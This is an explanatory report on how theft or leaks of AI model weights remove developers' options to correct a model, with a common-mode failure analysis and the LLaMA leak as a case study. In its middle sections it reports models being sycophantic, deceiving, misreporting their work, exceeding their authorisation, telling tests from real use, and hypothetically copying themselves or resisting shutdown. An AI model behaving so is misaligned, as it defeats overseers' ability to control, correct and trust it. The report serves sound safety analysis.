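# How stolen or leaked AI model weights remove several correction options at once

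## What are model weights, and how does holding them let a developer correct a model?

Model weights are the learned numbers inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect) and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control, and customers use those models over the internet. If a model turns out to have a fault, the company can limit it, change it or switch it off for all its customers at once, because they all depend on the copy the company runs. A thief who takes the weights, or an insider who puts them on a public website, creates another copy, which the company cannot switch off.

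A correction option is any way to stop, limit or change a model after someone finds a fault in it. When a model's weights are stolen or leaked, how much the developer loses depends on which correction options it had and what each one needs to work.

### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

Today's models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two units, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*. An algorithm sets these strengths during training, adjusting them a little when the model makes a mistake. The first stage, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way and can go back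 to any they have kept.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or score its answers and train it to give more like the high-scoring ones. Much of a chatbot's tendency to decline dangerous requests comes from this stage. The tendency is therefore stored in the weights, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove that tendency with more training.

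Running a finished model is called inference. The hardware takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through the weights and produces the reply one token at a time. Inference is much cheaper than training. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. According to RAND, a person who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power for inference to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because many engineers have to know it, one of them could memorise it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

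### One request, from arrival to reply

Customers usually reach such a model through an app or through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which other software sends requests. Suppose that a user asks for help with a piece of computer code. Companies differ in the details, but a typical request meets these points of intervention:

1. The request arrives at the developer's servers with an account attached. The developer can turn the account away, or admit only accounts on an approved list.
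2. A counter checks how many requests the account has sent in the past hour or day. The developer can lower the cap.
3. A filter scans the text for signs of an attack or a forbidden purpose. The developer can block the request or flag it for a human reviewer.
4. The servers put standing instructions, the system prompt, in front of the user's words. The developer can rewrite them without touching the weights.
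5. The hardware runs the weights and generates the reply. The developer chooses which checkpoint to run. It can also monitor the internal computations and the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer.
6. If the model calls a tool, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, the call goes through further software. The developer can withdraw the tool, or confine it to a sandbox, an environment sealed off from outside systems.
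7. Another filter scans the reply. The developer can withhold or alter it, and the servers keep a log for later investigation.

Only the generation of the reply needs the weights. The rest is software that the developer has wrapped around them.

A determined attacker can get past much of this. Bengio and colleagues cite an exercise in which participants collected more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their makers' rules. But the developer has repeated chances to notice trouble and respond, for example by adding a new filter.

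### The correction options and what they require

Testing before release misses some faults, and others arise only afterwards. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons. Testing methods are immature, and the range of uses is enormous. Some harms appear only when a model interacts with other systems or real adversaries, and a deceptive model might behave well as long as its surroundings look like a test. Users also find ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. The paper therefore groups the actions a developer can take after release into five categories, which fill the first five rows below. Recall overlaps with the paper's shutdown category, and retraining with its removal of dangerous capabilities, but they are listed separately because their requirements differ.

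| Option | What the developer does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Bars certain accounts or groups, or admits only an approved list | Knowledge of who the users are, including people who reach the model through another company's product |
| Limits on frequency | Caps prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Traffic that passes through the developer's own counters |
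| Limits on features | Shortens the text the model can take into account, filters output, withdraws customers' fine-tuning, restricts autonomous action | Control of the software around the model and, for some changes, of the weights |
| Limits on uses | Forbids high-stakes applications, cuts off tools, offers a narrower version | Contract terms, identity checks, and the power to cut off customers who break the rules |
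| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts the power, deletes the model, or bars its return until an independent review | Command of the machines that run it, and a fallback for customers who depend on it |
| Recall | Withdraws the model wherever it runs, partner companies included | A record of every copy, and partners with a duty to comply |
| Staged rollout | Gives the model to successively larger groups, with a chance to stop between stages | Early users who cannot pass the model on, and signals good enough to reveal a fault |
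| Retraining | Alters the weights and replaces the old version with the new one | The weights, training data, computing power, time for tests, and users who cannot stay with the old version |

These options differ in how much they change the model. Lowering the cap on requests slows misuse but leaves the model as it was. Retraining changes the model, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. Deleting the weights would remove the capability, provided that no other copy exists.

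A developer that controls the weights may still be unwilling to correct the model. A shutdown breaks the products that customers have built on the model and may send them to a competitor, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write the right to correct into their contracts and arrange fallbacks in advance. They mention that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither model had been available long enough for many users to depend on it. A company might hesitate much longer to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies rely on.

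OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates how quickly a staged rollout can now move. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and then, "over the coming days", to paying ChatGPT users and through the API. A few days is enough to catch a glaring fault but leaves little time to find one that appears only in rare circumstances.

A developer's many options for correcting a model provide defence in depth only if they can fail separately. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) list among the dangers what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which one event makes several defences fail at once.

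### Two corrections: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI provisionally traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

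The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The early stage of the staged rollout was misleading because users liked the update partly for its sycophancy.

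By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the update first went out. Both fixes relied on ChatGPT's traffic going through OpenAI's servers, so users didn't have to install or agree to anything. The restoration also required a usable older checkpoint.

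With GPT-6.1 Astra, the correction came before release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within the scope of its authorisation and in how it told users about its work (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the Wall Street Journal's report that, in internal tests, the model showed more deception than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had done. In these tests it also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be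 unsafe.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The version after GPT-6 Astra still fell short on staying within scope. The two findings may come from different tests, so they do not prove a relapse, but they suggest that a developer cannot count on a fix carrying over to the next version.

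OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes safety documentation in which OpenAI rates the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. So the September decision gave OpenAI about seven weeks and a different model that still had part of the fault. After a release is withheld, the checkpoint still exists unless the developer deletes it, and the protection lasts only as long as the checkpoint stays with the developer.

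### Theft, leak, misuse, distillation and open release

News reports often call a model "stolen" when no one has taken its weights. Five kinds of event need to be distinguished because they leave the developer with very different powers to correct the model.

Weight theft is the copying of weights by someone not permitted to hold them. A weight leak is the spread of weights beyond the group meant to hold them, usually in public. A thief who posts the files online does both, but a spy service may steal weights and keep them secret, and a researcher may leak a copy they were allowed to hold. In all these cases, someone outside the developer's control, called a copy-holder here, can run the original model.

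Unauthorised use through an interface is less serious than a theft or leak of the weights. An intruder may use another customer's password or trick the model into answering a forbidden question, but each request still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can close the account, tighten the filter or withdraw the model. RAND therefore treats misuse of legitimate APIs as a separate problem from the security of the weights.

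Distillation, which lies in between, means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A competitor can do this through an ordinary account, without obtaining the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights and may reproduce many of the teacher's abilities, but the teacher's developer cannot correct it. The developer keeps full control of the original, and can detect and cut off the accounts involved while the copying is going on. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2.

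An open-weight model is one whose developer has deliberately published the weights for download. The loss of control resembles that of a public leak, and Bengio and colleagues call it irreversible. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it. But a developer that plans to publish can first filter dangerous material out of the training data or give outside auditors full access. A developer whose weights are stolen may have done neither, because it relied on the filters and limits on its own servers.

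A model might also copy itself to outside machines without authorisation, and the developer would probably have no control over the copy. O'Brien and colleagues called such self-copying hypothetical in 2023.

### The argument that there may be only one try

Developers can try again after most faults, as they did with GPT-4o, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks they may not be able to after the most important one. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argued that people must get the aims of a sufficiently powerful AI system right on the first critical try. Engineers ordinarily learn by building something, watching it fail and rebuilding it, but nobody would be left to rebuild a system that had killed everyone. He also thinks engineers cannot safely learn on weaker systems instead, because methods that work on those may fail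 on more powerful ones. He and Nate Soares made the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Even people who take the danger seriously dispute the claim. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that there is a first critical try but argued that earlier experiments and failures can teach us something about it. The disagreement depends largely on whether a model's behavior in tests predicts its behavior when the stakes are real. OpenAI's documentation, as thezvi quotes it, records more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra that the model distinguishes tests from real use. This recent finding weakens the tests as evidence and so counts somewhat against Christiano's side, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is coming.

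Rolling back a model would not help after a disaster of the kind Yudkowsky describes. The power to stop or withdraw a model is therefore most useful earlier, when a dangerous fault has appeared but has not yet done irreversible harm. A developer whose weights have been stolen or leaked by then can no longer use that power on every copy.

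## Why does one copy of the weights defeat several correction options at once?

A developer's correction options all work through machines the developer controls, though they look like separate safeguards because different people and programs carry them out. Someone with a copy of the weights runs the model on other machines, where the developer cannot log, count or filter its use.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list seven things a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. After a download, they write, the developer loses each of these "with respect to that copy". They were writing about published weights, but the same applies to stolen ones, because the loss depends on where the model runs and not on how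 the weights got there. Toh and Jain inferred this loss from how hosted systems work and did not measure it, so each option is worth checking separately.

### What each option loses

Revoking access is the simplest case. Closing an account shuts a person out only while the developer's servers are the sole route to the model. Someone who has the weights doesn't need an account, and decides who else may use the copy. The developer can still close any accounts the copy-holder has, which may keep them away from later models, and shut out people who abuse the official service.

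Someone with a copy of the weights also escapes the company's rate limits. A cap normally slows down anyone who wants thousands of fraudulent messages in a night, and it gives the company time to notice. A copy-holder is limited only by its own hardware, though that can be a real constraint. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and they expect the risk of misuse to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer.) A small criminal gang with a stolen frontier model might get fewer replies a day than a paying customer of the official service, but hardware would hardly limit a state with its own data centres.

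Staged rollout also depends on control of the weights, because it works by letting the developer stop between stages. A thief who copies the weights before or during the first stage does not have to wait for the later ones. If someone had already copied GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, OpenAI's decision to withhold it would have kept it from everyone except whoever had the copy. After a theft, a developer doing a staged rollout would still learn from its early users and could warn others about what it found. But it might have to reconsider the slow schedule, because further delay would keep the model from people who defend computer systems while a possible attacker already had it.

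A developer relies on its logs to decide which other correction options to use, and on whom. Those logs don't record requests to a copy on somebody else's machine. According to Tse and colleagues, the developer then cannot observe how people deploy the model, detect patterns of abuse, or trace a particular misuse to its source. The developer may still get indirect evidence if a security company finds signs of the model in the traces left by an attack, or if the copy-holder openly sells access to it. Logs can reveal misuse before it causes harm, but this indirect evidence usually appears afterward.

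Filters are not part of the weights, so someone with a copy of the weights has no filters unless they steal those too or write new ones. Some companies also add hidden marks to a model's output so that others can recognise it as machine-made. This step is separate from the weights too, and Tse and colleagues note that a person who runs the model locally can leave it out. The copy does include the model's trained refusals, but more training can remove them.

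Losing filters matters more for recent models than for older ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, from pre-release tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The case for releasing such a model depends partly on its safeguards, but a thief gets the model without any safeguards that run on the company's servers.

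A developer that hosts its model can update it by changing the checkpoint behind the service, but this does nothing to a copy elsewhere. Weights are a file of numbers and, unlike a phone or laptop, contain no program that contacts the developer and installs updates. Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those downstream developers who choose to adopt it. A thief is unlikely to ask for a fix, and the developer would have to hand over more weights to supply one.

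Recall is the most demanding option because everyone who runs a copy has to cooperate. Car makers can recall cars they don't control because drivers want working brakes and, in many countries, the law supports the maker. Someone who stole a model for its ability to attack computers, however, does not see that ability as a defect to be fixed. The developer can still withdraw the model from its own customers and from partner companies under contract, but that takes it away from honest users while the thief keeps it.

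| Option | What it does | Why it needs control of every running copy | What remains once a copy-holder can run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Withdraws the model wherever it runs | The developer can stop only machines that it or a contracted partner operates | Withdrawal from the developer's own customers, and a request to everyone else |
| Revocation of access | Stops service to an account | An account matters only while the developer's servers are the sole route to the model | A bar on the developer's own service and later models |
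| Staged rollout | Allows a halt before more people get the model | A person with the weights does not have to wait for the next stage | Lessons from the developer's own users |
| Use monitoring | Reveals faults and misuse through logs | Requests to another machine leave no entry in the developer's logs | Indirect evidence, often after the harm |
| Server-side filters | Block dangerous requests and replies | The filters are separate programs that run beside the model | Refusals trained into the weights, until someone trains them away |
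| Rate limits | Cap the number of requests | The counter covers only traffic through the developer's servers | The limits of the copy-holder's hardware and staff |
| Pushed updates | Replace a faulty version for all users | The weights contain no program that fetches updates | A fix that the copy-holder is free to ignore |

### Why a release is so hard to reverse

Tse and colleagues call the release of weights one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot close one it has published. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) writes that none of the developer's interventions exist once the public can download the weights. This is accurate for the downloaded copies, but the developer may also host the model and can keep correcting the hosted version.

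Weights are files, so a thief who returns a stolen hard drive may have kept a copy that works as well as the original, and a thief who kept no copy could not prove it. To undo a release, the developer would have to find every copy and know that it had found them all. The loss is therefore irreversible in practice, though not in principle, since the police might conceivably seize a stolen drive before anyone copied it. The chance of recovery shrinks each time someone passes the file on.

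A new holder can also alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Toh and Jain list training it for another purpose, merging it with other models, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, building it into an agent that uses tools, and passing the result on. A developer trying to recall the model would then have to find a family of related models, and a search for files identical to the original would miss most of them. The original safety tests don't cover the altered versions either. Toh and Jain stress that a model that passes an evaluation may still have descendants that would have failed it, with nobody in a position to test them before use.

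Theft creates a further problem with those tests. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer who plans to publish weights should require a wider safety margin before release, and should treat a given dangerous ability as a warning sign earlier, because it will have few ways to intervene afterwards. They say a company that keeps its weights can tolerate a more dangerous model, since restricted access and built-in safeguards reduce some of the risk. If those weights are stolen, the model becomes close to an open one after the company has already judged it by the looser standard.

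### Common-mode failure and the beta-factor model

Reliability engineers know this pattern from power stations and aircraft. Suppose a plant has three backup pumps and needs only one to work. If each pump fails to start one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Joint failure is far more likely if the pumps draw power from one cable, or if the same technician fitted the same faulty seal to each. A single event can then stop all three, which is called a common-mode failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992), a manual for people who assess nuclear plants, uses the corresponding term "common-cause failure" for multiple failures that arise from shared root causes.

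The beta-factor model gives a simple way of putting numbers on the problem. It goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. Let *p* be the probability that one component fails when somebody needs it. The model divides this probability into two parts. A fraction, β (beta), comes from causes that disable all the components together, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. For *n* components, the probability that all of them fail is then approximately

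βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of the shared cause. The second is the chance that every component happens to fail for its own separate reason. (Adding the two slightly overstates the total, because both things could happen on the same occasion, but at these sizes the error is negligible.)

Suppose three correction options (a filter, account closures and a return to an older checkpoint) each fail 10% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If half of each option's failures come from one shared cause, such as theft of the weights, then β is 0.5 and the probability is about 0.05 + 0.05³, or 5.0%. Each option still fails 10% of the time, but all three are now about 50 times as likely to fail together.

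| Number of options | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if half of each option's failures share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

Adding a fourth option that depends on the same weights lowers the chance that all the options fail from 5.01% to only 5.00%. If the options failed independently, it would make joint failure ten times rarer. Adding more options that depend on these weights can't bring the chance below 5%. A developer could do better by spending the same effort on security. If that effort halved the chance of theft and changed nothing else, the chance of joint failure would fall to about 2.5%. A fourth option that still worked after a theft, and failed one time in ten for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 0.5%.

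The example is not an estimate. Engineers derive β from years of records about pumps and valves, and no comparable record exists for frontier weights, so nobody knows whether the right figure for a given company is 0.5 or 0.05. The model also understates the problem in one respect. In the model, failure may or may not occur on each occasion, which fits a plant that can repair its cable before the next one. After a theft, the hosted options no longer work for that copy on any later occasion.

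### One cause or a chain of failures

Safeguards can also fail in succession, with one failure causing the next. On a developer's own service, a gap in monitoring can defeat revocation because nobody knows which account to close, and revocation works again once the developer repairs the monitoring. After a theft, revocation does nothing to the copy even if the developer knows the copy-holder's name and address. Monitoring and revocation have both failed for the same reason, and repairing one would not restore the other.

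Events do happen in sequence before and after a theft. Beforehand, an employee may give away a password, the account may have wider permissions than it needs, and staff may overlook an alarm about a large outgoing transfer. The company could have prevented the theft at any of these points. Afterwards, the copy-holder may train away the model's refusals and pass it to a friend, and it may end up in a criminal's toolkit. Each of these steps takes time and can go wrong. The claim that options fail at once is about the moment between these two sequences, when somebody outside the company becomes able to run the model.

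Discussions of open-weight models can easily blur the distinction between a common cause and a cascade. Tse and colleagues warn of "correlated and cascading failures" when many products build on a few base models. A flaw in the base model that appears in fifty products is a common cause. If one of those products then corrupts data that another relies on, that is a cascade. Someone who confuses the two may spend money on barriers between the products and leave the flaw in all fifty.

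### Shared failures among training methods

Defence in depth can also fail without any theft. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the methods researchers use to make models behave as intended would fail under the same conditions. They begin with arithmetic like Fleming's, but for the two extreme cases. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than using a single method that fails 1% of the time.

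Dung and Mai then set seven alignment methods against seven general conditions in which a method might fail. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies now train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model does some or all of the scoring according to written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. By Dung and Mai's assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

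- very high capabilities or sudden jumps in capability;
- a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour;
- emergent misalignment, in which narrow further training, for instance on insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- tasks on which judging an answer is about as hard as producing it;
- lessons from training that carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

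The two methods that use other AI systems as supervisors are also vulnerable to collusion between those systems. All three methods share weaknesses because they adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities, and because they need a supervisor who can tell good answers from bad.

Some of the other methods fail under different conditions but have larger drawbacks. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing its own goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then train those systems on the combined result. Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained that way.

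Dung and Mai rightly call their analysis highly exploratory. They judged the methods by reasoning and did not run experiments. Some details are also inconsistent. For example, their summary table lists iterated amplification as avoiding both feigned good behaviour and collusion, while the accompanying text says it may be prone to both. The finding about the three common methods is more reliable than the rest because it follows from the many techniques those methods share.

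The weakness that Dung and Mai describe lies in the model, so it affects every copy, including the one on the developer's servers. It may do damage without any thief or attacker, and it may never appear if the conditions that trigger it don't arise. Dependence on custody concerns where the weights are, so every filter and counter can work as designed and still have no effect on a copy somewhere else. Dung and Mai recommend variety, which is sound advice against a shared technical weakness, but neither better filters nor a greater variety of them would help with a copy outside the developer's custody.

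Theft and the tendency of training safeguards to fail together make each other worse. Dung and Mai deliberately left monitoring and governance controls out of their comparison, but they consider these promising additions to defence in depth because they differ so much from training methods. A developer could monitor a model closely in case its training had gone wrong, which is a sensible second defence against a model that feigns good behaviour. But theft removes the monitoring and leaves the copy with only the safeguards from its training, which in today's models are the ones most likely to fail together. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve, for example in case models start to resist shutdown. The developer could apply a reserve method to its own model but not to the stolen copy.

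### Conditions on "all at once"

The developer can still use every correction option on its own copy, but how much that helps depends on the fault. GPT-4o's sycophancy endangered the very large number of people who used ChatGPT, so the rollback would have done almost as much good even if a few people had held a stolen copy. But if a model can help somebody build a weapon, one determined group with one copy may be enough to cause the harm, and correcting the official version leaves most of the danger in place.

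The copy-holder also has to be able to run the model. An encrypted file can't be run without its key. Part of the weights may be of little use, and running a complete set still requires the architecture, suitable chips and people who know how to operate a large model. The developer can no longer prevent misuse of the copy, but none can happen until the copy-holder has all of these. That could take an amateur a long time and a rival laboratory very little.

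How much the developer can correct also depends on whether the copy-holder cooperates. A university group that received the files by mistake may well delete them or install a corrected version when the developer asks. In a public leak, only some holders will comply. If a fault harms the model's own users, a high rate of compliance recovers most of the benefit of a recall. But if the model has a capability that criminals want, even 95% compliance may achieve very little, because the people who refuse are the ones most likely to misuse it.

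Whoever runs a stolen or leaked copy, rather than the developer, can filter its replies, limit its use, watch its behaviour and switch it off. A thief has no reason to remove an ability that prompted the theft, but may want to correct some of the same faults as the developer, such as a tendency to deceive operators or delete their files. It is doubtful that the thief could do so, because they would often lack the developer's test results, training data and safety staff, and might not know that the faults existed.

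Loss of control means that an AI system escapes the direction of the people responsible for it. Tse and colleagues do not count it among the risks that open release increases, because they find no substantial evidence that it does. Z.AI publishes models itself and so has an interest in that conclusion, but Tse and colleagues promise to revise it if evidence appears. For now, the case for worrying about such faults in stolen models is an inference from the copy-holder's likely ignorance and carelessness. The case for worrying about misuse is more direct because the copy-holder intends the harm.

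Finally, what a thief gets depends on which checkpoint the thief takes. The finished model includes trained refusals, which someone has to remove. An early checkpoint may never have had refusals or any other safeguards. Dung and Mai note that a model fresh from pre-training often behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly, and that the training which makes it more harmless also makes it easier to use. But a group that knew how to complete the training could make the model useful and leave the refusals out.

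## What did the LLaMA leak and later cases show?

In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered copies to researchers it approved. A week later the weights leaked, and anyone could download them. Meta's notices, its statements to reporters and experiments by people who ran the model form a public record of which correction options Meta had before and after the leak. Two other cases help to interpret that record. An image model from the company behind NovelAI leaked in 2022, and in April 2026 outsiders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission but, as far as the press reports show, did not obtain its weights.

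### How LLaMA got out

LLaMA was a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. The licence allowed research but not commercial use. Meta wanted outsiders to work on problems such as bias and false information, but it argued that few could, because large models took so many resources to train and run. It therefore gave approved researchers the model files themselves.

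Meta gave up most of its correction options when it gave researchers copies of the weights, before anything leaked. It could not log, filter or limit what a researcher did with LLaMA on a university's computers. It still chose who received a copy, and it could hold those people to the licence. Because Meta knew who the recipients were, it still had a weak form of recall. If a serious fault had come to light at the end of February, it could have written to all of them and asked them to delete the files or install a new version.

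On 3 March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a torrent of the model. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so the file does not depend on any single website. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly and several torrents soon carried the weights. Somebody asked Meta to add a torrent link to its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

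The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the ones Meta had distributed and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak came from, though Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Futurism thought the files were most likely leaked by someone with early access. That is plausible because Meta had just sent them to many people outside the company, but a thief could also have taken them from one of those people.

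After the leak, Meta no longer controlled who held a copy. It could still contact the researchers it had approved, but not the strangers who had downloaded the torrent. LLaMA is an imperfect example of several options failing at once, because Meta had already given up monitoring, filters and rate limits when it handed over the files. The leak then removed the vetting that was supposed to make this safe.

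### What the takedown requests achieved

Within days, Meta was asking websites to remove the weights. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a notice that Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had made public. In it, Meta demanded the removal of one user's LLaMA repository (a project folder others can browse and copy) as an unauthorised distribution of its property. Delangue warned users not to upload the weights, and the repository was offline by the time Vice published.

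On 20 March, a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a larger request, the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), asking it to act against a repository called llama-dl. Other users had copied the repository into their own accounts. The contractor had looked at a sample of these copies, called forks, and alleged that all or most of the forks infringed Meta's copyright as the original did. Because the network contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them.

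One notice therefore dealt with 403 repositories, but 402 of them were copies that had appeared within 17 days of the torrent. The contractor alleged that the original repository hosted the material "and/or" helped people download it, so some of what GitHub acted against may have been directions to the weights rather than the weights themselves. The notice did not affect the torrents or the files people had already saved, and takedowns become less effective as such copies multiply.

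Takedowns did influence people who cared about Meta's rights. Researchers at Stanford University trained LLaMA to follow instructions and named the result Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the researchers held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. It calls it ironic that conscientious researchers would obey the rules while bad actors used the leaked copy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, similarly told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it.

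Meserole assumes that a malicious person could use what they found. For the first few days, there was reason to doubt this.

### From raw files to a laptop

Meta had not fine-tuned the leaked LLaMA to work as a chatbot, and running it took some technical knowledge. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint, because most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. Di Ferrante thought that anyone used to setting up servers for complex projects could run LLaMA, given time and instructions, but he had a workstation with four 24-gigabyte graphics processors, which few people own.

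The main obstacle was memory. A computer normally has to hold all of a model's weights in memory in order to run it at a useful speed. If a model has *N* weights and the computer stores each one in *b* bits, the weights take up *N* × *b* / 8 bytes. Developers commonly use 16 bits. Storing each weight less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits, saves memory at some cost in quality, a technique called quantisation. For the four LLaMA models the formula gives these sizes in gigabytes, before the extra memory that a running model needs:

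| Model | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 13 billion | 26 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 33 billion | 66 | 33 | 16.5 |
| 65 billion | 130 | 65 | 32.5 |

The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, fits on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with at most 80 gigabytes of memory, if each parameter is stored in 8 bits rather than 16. DeepLearning.AI reported that one user ran this model on a single A100 and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. The Verge put the price of renting an A100 at a few dollars an hour.

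The hardware barrier that Biderman described was real but did not last, partly because Meta had designed LLaMA to be small. The company said that its 13-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on many standard tests. LLaMA's small size made it useful to researchers without large budgets, but it also made the leak harder to contain. The largest models of 2026 are much harder to run, so a thief without a data centre would probably not repeat this progress in weeks.

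No one had to train refusals out of LLaMA, because it had few or none. Two US senators reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, but LLaMA wrote it.

### Alpaca, a descendant that its makers could withdraw

Stanford put Alpaca online as a chatbot and took it down shortly afterwards. The senators blamed incorrect information and troubling answers, and the news article they cited also mentioned rising costs. The researchers could withdraw Alpaca because they had kept the weights and ran the chatbot themselves.

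Alpaca and LLaMA contained much of the same knowledge and circulated in the same month. Stanford could stop offering Alpaca within days, while Meta was still sending letters about LLaMA. But shutting down Alpaca did not undo the LLaMA leak. Stanford could not prevent anyone with the original weights, the necessary skill and suitable training examples from attempting similar fine-tuning.

### Evidence of harm and benefit

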